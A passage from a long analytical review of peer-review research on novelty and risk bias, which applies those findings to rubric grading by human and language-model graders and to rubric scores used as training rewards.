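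The researchers also considered whether evaluators found unfamiliar work harder to judge. If so, scores for that work should have been more scattered around the same average. The scatter did not grow with novelty or with distance from the evaluator's field, but the averages shifted.

The researchers prefer an explanation based on the limits of expert judgment. Experts notice more about a proposal than outsiders do, and problems of feasibility or correctness are harder to see than promised benefits, so extra knowledge reveals more faults than merits. When an idea is far from what they know, experts try to understand it through familiar cases and misread it. This explanation fits all the patterns, but the experiment did not observe how evaluators reasoned. The researchers also accept that very novel proposals may have poorer prospects on average, in which case the low scores could be good forecasts.

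If they are instead mistakes, they mostly reflect a shared bias, which appeared even though the evaluators did not know the applicants' names.

### Criticism from other reviewers

The evaluators in that experiment worked alone, but reviewers on a panel learn each other's opinions, which could also lead them to prefer safe projects. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) studied this possibility in two competitions for medical research funding, where 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals. After entering a score, most evaluators saw a range, such as 1–3 or 7–9, that the researchers had made up but presented as other experts' scores. Evaluators could then revise their own scores.

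Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. A few evaluators in a control group were simply offered a chance to revise, and none changed anything.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the ends of the scale. An evaluator who has given the top score can only see lower scores and can only revise downward. In the middle of the scale, where the researchers could show either higher or lower scores, evaluators lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when the researchers compared the same evaluator's reviews of different proposals. Criticism may therefore have more influence than praise, but how much more is unclear.

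The evaluators' written explanations suggest how this could happen. When evaluators had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments dealt with the evaluation criteria, compared with 74% when they had seen higher scores. Many of the comments written after lower scores described weaknesses that the evaluator now found in the proposal. Lane and colleagues infer that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths and some weaknesses. Conventional projects may well have fewer weaknesses, but the main analysis did not test whether novel proposals lost more points than others.

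The way funders combine scores could have a similar effect. If bold proposals divide reviewers, they get middling averages and lose to proposals that everyone quite likes. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects with different sets of review scores. The researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. Many scientists would therefore take more risks than a rule based on averages allows. But the argument that averaging hurts novel work depends on such work dividing reviewers, and the medical school's evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others.

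### Risk and novelty in NIH renewals

Novelty and risk often go together but are different. Novelty is how far a project departs from earlier work. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) defines risk as uncertainty about whether a project can succeed. A project can fail because its hypothesis is wrong, its experiments prove too difficult, a competitor finishes first, or other scientists do not accept the result.

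They give two examples from medicine. The hypothesis that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was highly novel in the early 1980s and contradicted what doctors believed, but testing it was fairly simple. Judah Folkman's research on how tumours acquire blood vessels remained uncertain and technically difficult for more than a decade. By then, follow-up work might no longer have been novel but could still have been risky.

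Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 cycles of the main NIH grant for independent researchers, the R01, between 1980 and 2015. When a cycle ends, the holder can compete for another, and about 45% of the cycles led to a renewal. The researchers measured the risk of each grant in four ways, using the papers it had produced. They then compared the renewal rates of the riskiest and safest tenth on each measure, adjusting for the characteristics of the investigator, institution and grant:

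| Measure | Grants that count as risky | Renewal rate compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Their papers range from highly cited to barely cited | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite their results but not the work they built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Their papers combine keywords in ways that are new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
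| Standing out | Their papers combine keywords in ways that other grant holders in the field do not | 4.0 points lower |

More than half of each gap comes from the safest grants' higher renewal rates. On disruption, for example, the safest tenth had a renewal rate 8.9 points higher than grants in the middle, while the riskiest tenth had a rate only 2.2 points lower. The figures therefore show an advantage for safe work at least as clearly as a penalty for risk. The most disruptive grants of all were renewed somewhat more often than those just below them.

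These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim a causal effect. They also judged how risky the research was by its published results. A grant that produced one famous paper and one uncited paper counts as risky, but a panel that declined to renew it may have been responding to the uncited paper. Some investigators may not have applied for renewal, although the application figures suggest most did.

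Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for pivoting was similar whether or not a grant's original proposal had announced a change of direction. This suggests that the penalty isn't explained by panels punishing investigators for abandoning the research they had promised.

The data cover only grants that NIH had already funded once. If the first round of review also penalized risky projects, the full penalty would be larger than the one in the table.

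#### Higher renewal rates for novel research

Novelty, unlike risk, was associated with higher renewal rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs in a grant's papers that had first appeared together in PubMed within the previous three years. The advantage for novel grants was about as large as the penalty for risk, and adjusting for novelty did little to reduce that penalty.

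The NIH finding does not directly contradict the medical school experiment, which counted a pair of keywords as novel only if no paper had ever combined them. In the NIH data, a laboratory that quickly takes up a fashionable new technique also scores as novel, even if many others do the same. The association still held when the researchers counted only pairs from the previous year. But the NIH panels were judging teams that had already published on the new topic, while the medical school's evaluators had only a plan to read.

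#### Whether the penalty is too large

A funder may have good reasons to avoid some risky projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty for risk should at least be smaller where little is known about a project's value, as with new investigators and new topics, because a funder learns more from trying such projects. They found that the penalty was instead larger for new investigators on most measures. For novel topics, it was larger on pivoting and standing out, but they could not distinguish it from the penalty for less novel work on the other two measures.

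They also examined the outcomes of grants that NIH renewed. If panels set a higher bar for risky grants, the risky ones they renew should be unusually good. Patents cited the later papers of risky grants more often, as this would predict. But the test is not conclusive, since a grant may count as risky partly because it produced a hit, and a laboratory with one hit may go on to produce more work that inventors use. The association also reversed on the measure of extreme outcomes when the researchers adjusted for papers from the earlier cycle.

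In a revised version, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as an investigator's advance choice to commit effort to a project whose possible outcomes are wider or less well understood than those of the alternatives. Risky grants are still renewed less often on all four measures, and the penalty is larger for new investigators. The new definition makes one weakness of the measures more obvious, because investigators don't choose how often other people will cite their results.

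A study of hypothetical proposals, presented at the Peer Review Congress, also suggests that risk matters to reviewers. Scores for a project's approach were associated with its overall score in every scenario, while scores for significance and innovation were more strongly associated with it in the control scenario than in the others. The researchers concluded that judgments of risk dominate reviewers' evaluations.

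### Novel applicants and familiar proposals

Reviewers usually know who wrote a proposal, so they may respond to the applicant's record as well as the idea. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) studied 255 applications to a Swiss programme for collaborative research between 2008 and 2012. They counted as novel any scientist who, in the previous three years, had published a paper citing two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. At least 20 later papers also had to cite the same pair within five years, which excludes unusual pairings that had little influence.

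Applications led by a novel scientist received grades 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale, and their chance of funding was 31 percentage points lower after adjustment for other characteristics. The reported percentages imply that only about 35 applications had a novel leader and that about ten of these won funding. Their success rate was therefore a little under 30%, compared with 47% for the rest, an unadjusted gap of about 19 points.

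Applications also did clearly worse when more than two thirds of the team were novel scientists, but a small share of novel scientists made no clear difference. The low success rate did not seem to discourage novel scientists, who were more likely than others to apply.

Ayoubi and colleagues call their result a bias, but they measured the novelty of scientists' earlier papers, not of their proposals. A scientist with an unusual publication can submit a conventional project, and the committee may have had reasons for a low grade that are not in the data. The findings are still consistent with those from the medical school, where the evaluators did not know the applicants' names.

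Proposals written with the help of AI provide more indirect evidence. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that these proposals resemble previously funded work more closely and win more often. One of the researchers suggests that reviewers may reward incremental projects that are easy to carry out and produce several papers, and that AI helps applicants fit this template. But AI may also make proposals clearer, and the scientists who use it may differ from those who don't, so the resemblance may not be why these proposals win.

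### Finished papers

Evidence from journals suggests the opposite. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. Two, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, are in the life sciences, and the other 47 are in the physical sciences.

The researchers measured novelty from the journals that a manuscript cites. For each pair of cited journals, they compared the number of papers that cite both with the number expected if citations were shuffled at random:

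**Familiarity of a pair = (observed number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation of the expected number**

If 40 papers cite both journals, while random shuffling gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair scores (40 − 100) ÷ 20 = −3 and is unusual. Teplitskiy and colleagues scored all the journal pairs in a manuscript's references, then measured its novelty by the 10th-percentile score, near the unusual end, and its conventionality by the median. A manuscript can therefore be both novel and conventional if most of its sources commonly appear together but a few do not.

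The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts in the sample. The most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. The difference was larger for conventionality, with the most conventional fifth 19.9 points above the least conventional. Manuscripts that combined an unusual element with a familiar foundation generally did best. At *Cell*, however, more conventional manuscripts did worse.

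Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, although those for the physical science journals favoured novel work. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors still accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, that difference was 18.1 points. Reviewers did not disagree more about novel manuscripts, which is further evidence against the idea that novel work loses out because it divides opinion.

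#### Missing rejections

This study's main weakness is that it lacks many of the rejected manuscripts. The researchers needed a published version to obtain most of the reference lists, and for *Cell* they could not include about half of the rejected submissions. This could create an apparent preference for novelty where none exists.

A journal might receive 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accept 20 of each. If researchers later find 30 of the rejected novel papers and 50 of the rejected ordinary ones, their data will show an acceptance rate of 40% for novel papers (20 of 50) and 29% for ordinary ones (20 of 70). The true rate is 20% for both, and the difference comes entirely from the rejected papers missing from the data.

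This could have happened if rejected novel papers were harder to find. Teplitskiy and colleagues had the original versions of 2,778 *Cell* submissions and found that novelty at submission also predicted acceptance, so changes during review are less likely to explain the result. The problem of missing papers remains, because this subset also included only manuscripts with a known published version.

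#### Rejected papers that later did well

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published, and the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited. Editors rejected 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers. The journals reject most submissions, so random selection would also have excluded most of the 14. Overall, papers with better reviews later received more citations. The study shows that editors can reject influential work, but it did not measure whether the rejected papers were unusually novel.

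Citations can also be slow to reflect the value of novel research. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) classed papers as novel if they cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. According to a summary by Teplitskiy and colleagues, these papers took longer to gain recognition and appeared in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. The analysis covered only published papers, so either rejection by more prominent journals or the authors' own choice of journal could explain the lower impact factors.

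The 49-journal study does not show the same delay. Novel manuscripts received more citations after one year. In the smaller set with five years of data, they received fewer, though that result changed with the choice of controls. Studies that use early citations to judge reviewers' decisions may therefore undervalue novel work, but by an uncertain amount.

### Why proposals and papers fare differently

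Reviewers of a finished paper can see whether the idea worked. Teplitskiy and colleagues use a mathematical model by Gross and Bergstrom to explain why this matters. In the model, scientists value results that change their beliefs. But a result can change them substantially only if scientists doubted it beforehand, and this doubt counts against the idea while it is still a proposal.

A reviewer without any bias could rate the same idea poorly as a proposal and well as a paper. In an invented example, the reviewer gives a surprising hypothesis a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, so the proposal will probably fail. The experiment then produces data that are 50 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, which raises the odds to 50 to 9, or a probability of about 85%. Equally strong data would raise a safer hypothesis from 80% to more than 99%. The safer idea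 was more likely to succeed as a proposal, but the surprising one makes the more interesting paper because the data raised its probability by 75 percentage points instead of about 20.

The model explains why novel work might do badly with funders and well with journals, but it doesn't rule out bias. Reviewers could also underestimate the chance that an unfamiliar idea will work, as Boudreau and colleagues suspect, in which case the model would explain only part of the difference.

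Journals and funders also differ in who makes the decisions. Much of the preference for novelty at journals comes from editors, who choose among papers and may want ones that will attract attention. Grant decisions depend more on reviewers' scores, and reviewers at the 49 journals were close to neutral about novelty.

The studies also do not agree on what novelty is:

| Study | What counts as novel | What reviewers judged | Result for novel work |
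|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Keyword pairs that no paper had combined | A short proposal | Lower scores for the most novel fifth |
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Keyword pairs first combined in the past three years | A renewal request from a funded laboratory | More renewals |
| Ayoubi and colleagues | Applicants' recent papers with new pairs of cited journals | A proposal and its applicants | Lower grades and fewer awards |
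| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Unusual pairs of cited journals | A finished manuscript | More acceptances |

These measures can rate the same work differently. A biologist who borrows a statistical method from economics may cite an unusual pair of journals while writing about a familiar topic. A team that applies a common laboratory method to a newly discovered virus will have new keyword pairs, even though its references look ordinary. Neither measure indicates how risky the project is.

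### How much of the claim stands

Peer review does not always favour conventional work. At journals, novel manuscripts were more likely to succeed, and even at the medical school, moderate novelty was associated with higher scores. NIH also renewed novel lines of research more often.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that reviewers of plans for future research probably give lower scores to the most novel proposals, and that funders tend to prefer safer lines of work. None of these studies randomised novelty or risk, so it is unclear how large any penalty is and how much of it is a mistake. The strong preference for conventional sources at most of the 49 journals also suggests that novel work does better when it builds on something familiar.

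None of the measures identifies reasoning that is correct but unexpected. They compare a work's keywords or references with those of earlier papers, or its results with what others did later, and do not record whether an argument is valid. The energy solution in the slope example would not count as novel on any of them, because conservation of energy is a standard method for such problems. It was unexpected only to the rubric's author. A proposal with many new keyword pairs may also contain an elementary error. If a reviewer rejected a sound argument because its method was unfamiliar, these datasets would record only the low score or the rejection.

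## Which peer review findings carry over to rubrics

The studies of reviewers did not examine rubrics, so applying their results to rubric grading requires an argument. One possible argument is that graders will behave like reviewers because both turn a piece of scientific work into a score. Reviewers often disagree, and they may undervalue the most novel research plans, so by this argument graders would also disagree and would undervalue unexpected answers.

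This argument probably overstates how much graders will disagree, because a rubric tells them what to look for. Its conclusion about unexpected answers is more plausible, but the cause would be different. A reviewer may doubt that a strange idea will work, whereas a rubric may have no points for it.

### Quality, shared bias and noise

The same simple model fits both procedures:

**Score = quality + shared bias + noise**

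Quality is the score the work deserves. In the slope example, the energy solution deserves 10 points but gets 2 under the rubric, so the shared bias is −8. If one grader misreads a line and awards 3 points, the extra point is noise.

Helena Kraemer of Stanford University set out an equivalent model in a commentary on Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1991). She uses the correlation between reviewers' errors instead of separating bias from noise. If the correlation is 0, the errors are all noise, and if it is 1, every reviewer makes the same error.

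A bias that all graders share affects the ranking of answers only if it differs from one answer to another. If every grader takes one point off every answer, the order stays the same, although some answers may drop below a pass mark. The slope rubric is more harmful because it takes eight points off one correct solution and none off another.

Repeat reviews can't separate quality from shared bias. Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the variance in NeurIPS scores to shared quality, but that half would also include any bias the reviewers had in common.

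### What averaging removes

When graders' errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* graders' scores:

**Reliability of the average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)**

Here *r* is the reliability of a single grader's score. In another commentary on Cicchetti, Lawrence Stricker of the Educational Testing Service compares a reviewer to a single item on a test. One item is a poor measure of ability, but a test with many items can be a good one.

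A reliability of 0.2 is near the low end of the estimates for single grant reviewers. With three reviewers, the formula gives (3 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.2), or 0.43. With sixteen, it gives 3.2 ÷ 4, or 0.8.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, made a less favourable estimate. They had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, half of them in an early version that NIH had not funded, and each proposal received about 26 reviews. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer, and reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers. NIH eventually funded all 48 projects, so a narrow range of quality may have lowered these reliability estimates.

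Few funders could find 48 reviewers for each proposal, but an AI developer can easily run a language model 48 times and average the scores. Averaging makes scores more reliable, but it helps much less with the energy solution because it doesn't change the expected score. Suppose that graders give this solution 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 because some are more generous than others. Averaging 16 of their scores cuts the standard error to 2 ÷ √16, or 0.5, but the expected score is still 2.

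Using sixteen graders instead of one reduces the mean squared error, which combines both kinds of error, by only about 6%, from 8² + 2² = 68 to 8² + 0.5² = 64.25. It also makes the result more misleading, because a developer who sees one score of 2 might suspect a harsh grader, but an average of 2 from sixteen graders looks like solid evidence that the answer is poor.

Majority voting can be worse than averaging. Suppose each grader has a 30% chance of noticing that the energy solution is valid and giving it full credit. Averaging the grades preserves some of that credit, but if fifteen graders vote independently, a majority will credit the solution only about 5% of the time.

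### Higher reliability with lower validity

Kraemer warns that a reliable measure may be only a "highly reproducible wrong answer". She adds that people can increase reliability at the expense of validity. An invented comparison shows how. One group of graders follows a rubric closely and shares its penalty for unforeseen answers. The other group has no such penalty but grades less consistently:

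| | Graders who share a penalty | Graders without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the shared penalty | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of noise | 0.5 | 1 |
| ICC for one grader | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with quality, one grader | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with quality, average of sixteen | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Every stable difference between answers counts as real in the ICC, including the penalty. The ICC is (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.8 for the first group and 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 for the second. The correlation with quality is the square root of the share of variance that comes from quality alone, which is √(1 ÷ 2.5) = 0.63 for the first group and √(1 ÷ 2) = 0.71 for the second.

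With sixteen graders, the noise variance falls to a sixteenth, but the penalty doesn't change. The first group's correlation rises only to √(1 ÷ 2.03), or 0.70, while the second group's rises to √(1 ÷ 1.06), or 0.97. An unlimited number of graders from the first group would reach only 0.71, the same as one grader from the second group.

In the example, the penalty is unrelated to answer quality. A penalty that fell mainly on poor answers would do less harm and might even help.

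Noise is still worth reducing. If the first group kept its penalty but had a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.5, one grader's correlation with quality would fall from 0.63 to 0.58. A stricter rubric improves a single grader's scores as long as it removes more noise variance than it adds in bias variance. In the table, going from the second group to the first removes 0.5 of noise variance, so the change would help a single grader if the penalty's variance were below 0.5. That limit shrinks as a developer averages more graders. With sixteen, it is 0.5 ÷ 16, or about 0.03, because averaging has already removed most of the noise.

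#### Real examples

Something similar may happen in grant review, where Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about most other criteria. They speculate that reviewers simply count publications and past grants, which is reliable but not necessarily valid. In another commentary on Cicchetti, a contributor argues that ratings correlate more strongly when reviewers all favour well-known researchers and institutions.

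Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested how clearer criteria affect grading by language models. They had five models grade the same material, found the parts of the rubric on which the models disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts. For summaries of news articles, agreement among the models (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

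*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a flawed grader can look as consistent as a perfect one. Zhu constructed short science answers, each containing a known subset of ten checklist items. A language model judged 180 of these answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the items. A standard measure of whether the items rank answers consistently was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered it to about 0.47. The model's errors clustered within particular answers and questions, so they looked like real differences between answers. The near-perfect match was partly a coincidence, but the example shows why judging a grader requires known correct verdicts.

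Two commentaries on Cicchetti argue against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one, Henry Roediger, a former journal editor, notes that editors could raise reliability by sending each paper only to like-minded reviewers, which he assumes nobody would seriously propose. In the other, a former editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* writes that too much agreement is a sign that the reviewers were poorly chosen and some are redundant. Kraemer recommends reviewers from different specialties because their errors should be less correlated. This may lower reliability, but it should make the average of their scores more valid.

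### Proposals and answers

Roediger calls a grant proposal a "promissory note". A reviewer can justify a low score for a novel proposal by doubting that the work will succeed, and such doubts might explain part of the mixed evidence on novel proposals. They don't apply to a finished answer, so a grader can't use them to justify marking down a correct derivation.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, classify ten common review criteria by how well reviewers can check them at the time of the decision. They rate only completeness of reporting as relatively easy to check. Reviewers can partly check technical correctness but may miss deeper errors, and no one can reliably establish novelty or significance in advance. Scientific rubrics mostly give points for correctness, so they avoid the criteria that are hardest to verify. But on a research-level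 question, a grader may be no more able than a reviewer to find a subtle error.

Checkable answers make shared bias easier to detect in rubric grading than in peer review, but they don't reduce it. To detect it, a developer has to look for correct answers with low scores, and a high ICC won't prompt that check.

### Who sets the standard

Peer reviewers already score work against criteria and still don't agree much, so dividing a judgment into named parts doesn't guarantee consistency. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012) lists the reliability of single reviewers' scores at the Australian Research Council as 0.17 for originality, 0.15 for methodology and 0.16 for scientific merit, slightly below the 0.19 to 0.21 for overall ratings.

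Lee, a philosopher, argues that some of this disagreement is reasonable. Two experts can agree that novelty matters and still disagree about whether a paper is novel, because they differ on which aspects of novelty are important. She cites a study of more than 400 reviews of psychology manuscripts, in which pairs of reviewers rarely raised the same points. They commented on different aspects of the paper instead of contradicting each other. Pier and colleagues found that NIH reviewers also differ in how they convert strengths and weaknesses into scores.

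A rubric for a scientific question limits graders' freedom to interpret and weight the criteria themselves. "Finds the acceleration (5 m/s²)" leaves much less room for interpretation than "originality" does, and fixed points replace each reviewer's own weighting. A rubric that awards points for "sound reasoning" would again leave the interpretation to the grader, so agreement should depend on how specific the criteria are.

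However, fixing a standard doesn't settle which standard is right. Suppose a second author writes a rubric for the slope question with energy conservation in mind. The energy solution could then earn 10 points under the new rubric and 2 under the old one, even if the graders using each rubric agree perfectly. Experts still disagree, but the disagreement is now between rubric authors instead of graders, and no one can see it when each question has only one rubric.

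Studies of graders can easily miss mistakes in the rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for example, keeps the rubric fixed and varies the grader, then divides the variance in scores between answers, graders and the interaction of the two. This design suits the paper's question of how capable a grader needs to be, but any mistake in the rubric counts as a difference between answers.

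Using several rubrics would help where using several graders does not, provided that the rubrics' authors overlook different things. In the first group in the table, the shared penalty had a variance of 1. Suppose four authors each write a rubric with an independent penalty with the same variance. With one grader for each rubric, the correlation between the average score and quality is √(1 ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 0.5/4)), or 0.85, compared with 0.70 for sixteen graders using a single rubric. If all four authors learned the subject from the same textbook, they might all miss the same method, and the gain would be smaller.

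A written rubric has one advantage over a reviewer's habits. Once someone notices the missing method, the author can correct the rubric, and every grader will apply the correction.

### Errors that language models share

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes independent errors, which is a strong assumption for language models with similar training. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far errors overlap when models choose the better of two responses. They express the result as the number of independent graders that would provide the same amount of information:

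**Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)**

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders. Kraemer's formula for the validity of an average contains the same expression. For ten graders built from five openly available models, ρ was 0.21, so they were equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent graders. At this correlation, adding graders could never raise the effective number above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about five.

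More capable models also made correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on more than 90% of the pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of graders does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and these three models had the most accurate majority vote of all the groups tested. Their few remaining errors were hard for other models of the same kind to catch.

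Other recent studies also find that model judges tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Running one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of a single small model. At a correlation of 0.95, sixteen copies provide barely more information than one.

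People also share errors, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that models have blind spots of their own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares models and people more directly. On essays by language learners, four automated graders had an average weighted kappa of 0.38 with one another but only 0.18 with the human labels. Human raters had a kappa of 0.50 with the average of their colleagues' ratings. The models therefore seem to have shared a standard that the people did not. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, or that the labels may contain errors. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) likewise notes that an unreliable human reference limits what a comparison with it can show.

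The most worrying pattern for unforeseen answers appears in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used a judge model's own answers as the standard for marking other models. This overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that the judge also gave, and underrated models more accurate than the judge, whose correct answers were rejected when the judge was wrong. A sound reference answer should prevent many of these mistakes, but it can also lead a grader to reject a correct answer that looks different from it.

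### Scores as training rewards

The effect of a biased rubric can accumulate in reinforcement learning, because the model changes directly in response to its scores thousands of times. A journal's decision, by contrast, affects one paper. Authors may learn over time what reviewers like, but they also have their own opinions about what is worth doing.

Suppose a model solves the slope problem using forces half the time and using energy the other half. The rubric gives the force solution 10 points and the energy solution 2. If each round of training doubles the odds of the higher-scoring method, the odds after five rounds are 32 to 1, and the model uses energy only 3% of the time. On a benchmark, the same rubric would underrate each energy solution by 8 points but would not make them rarer.

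Noise is less harmful in this setting. A random error favours the force solution one time and the energy solution another, so these errors partly cancel out over many answers. Training is therefore similar to averaging over many graders, which does not remove a consistent bias.

How much the model loses depends on the other questions. If some rubrics omit energy methods and others omit force methods, training may not make the model avoid either in general. But if most rubric authors write down the usual textbook solution, their omissions will all discourage the less common methods. Losing a method the rubric author didn't foresee also matters more when no other method is practical. On the slope problem, the model can still use forces if it loses the energy method.

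### Four predictions

If this analysis is right, tests of rubric grading should show the following:

1. Specific criteria and reference answers raise agreement between graders. The gain should be largest for criteria that name a value or a step, and small for criteria such as "explains clearly". If graders with a detailed rubric agree no better than graders who give an overall mark, the prediction is wrong.

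2. Agreement reveals little about how graders treat unforeseen correct answers. Rubrics with high agreement should sometimes give these answers low scores. Testing this requires answers that experts or a computer have shown to be correct without using the rubric.

3. More graders do not help unforeseen correct answers when all of them use the same rubric and share its bias. Their average score should become more stable without moving closer to the score they deserve. An improvement from adding different models would suggest that some of the error came from the graders, not from the rubric.

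4. Training on rubric scores enlarges the loss. A model should produce fewer correct answers by routes that earn no points as training continues, and its rubric score may rise faster than the quality of its answers. The prediction would fail if such routes remained as common as before, or if rubrics for different questions had omissions that offset one another.

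## How consistently graders apply a rubric

Graders who use specific criteria should agree with each other more than peer reviewers do. Most of the evidence supports this for both people and language models, but much of it comes from tasks where answers followed the official solution or graders only had to recall a scale.

### Teaching reviewers what the scores mean

Pier and colleagues found that NIH reviewers gave different scores for the same number of strengths and weaknesses. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested whether a short lesson could reduce this kind of disagreement. They randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or skip an 11-minute video explaining what each score from 1 to 9 on the NIH scale means and how minor, moderate and major weaknesses differ. The professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions taken almost word for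 word from NIH's definitions. For example, a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness should get a 5.

Professors who had watched the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently they scored, was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Experience made no detectable difference, although 46 of the professors had served on an average of 19 review panels each. Without the video, both experienced and new reviewers scored the weaker proposals too favourably.

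The professors did not read any proposals, and the video had just taught them the definitions they needed, so the study was closer to a memory test than to grant review. Sattler and colleagues say their results are probably a best case. The ICCs are also imprecise because the study used only four descriptions. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.71 to 0.99 with the video and 0.32 to 0.96 without it.

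Trials with real reviews are less encouraging. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* found that reviewers who received individual feedback reports agreed no better on scores than those who received a general report. Both groups received some feedback, so the trial can't show whether feedback is better than none. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which a self-taught course helped reviewers find more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement did not last.

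Such training teaches reviewers to convert judgments into numbers in the same way. A rubric with fixed points does this conversion for them.

### Experts marking the same proofs

Mathematics competitions are a closer comparison because their examiners apply a rubric to each problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) prepared 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They planted errors in the reference proofs, choosing errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points under the rubric. Two experts then graded the solutions independently from 0 to 7.

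The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Cohen's kappa treats every difference as a complete disagreement, so scores of 6 and 7 count as no closer than 0 and 7. The weighted version uses the square of the difference, which makes large disagreements count for much more than small ones:

**Weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders' scores ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)**

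Suppose one grader gives four proofs 0, 2, 5 and 7 points, and another gives them 1, 2, 7 and 6. The differences are 1, 0, 2 and 1, and their squares average 1.5. Pairing each of the first grader's scores with each of the second's gives 16 pairs, whose squared differences average 14. This is the average expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 14, or 0.89. Unweighted kappa would be 0.14, because it counts only exact matches and the graders gave the same score to only one proof.

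The two experts' scores had a weighted kappa of 0.76. The scores were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point of each other for 85%. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like an ICC, so 0.76 is about twice the reliability of a single grant reviewer's score in the NIH and Institute data.

The comparison favours the experts because each planted error matched a deduction in the rubric. All 48 solutions also started from the reference proof, so the experts never had to decide how to score an unfamiliar method.

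Experts also agreed closely on proofs written by AI systems. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had three experts grade 435 such proofs. More than one expert graded 41% of them, and the scores for those proofs were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. However, the experts worked in shared meeting rooms and could see an AI-generated judgment before choosing a grade, which may have brought their scores closer together.

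### Language models grading exam answers

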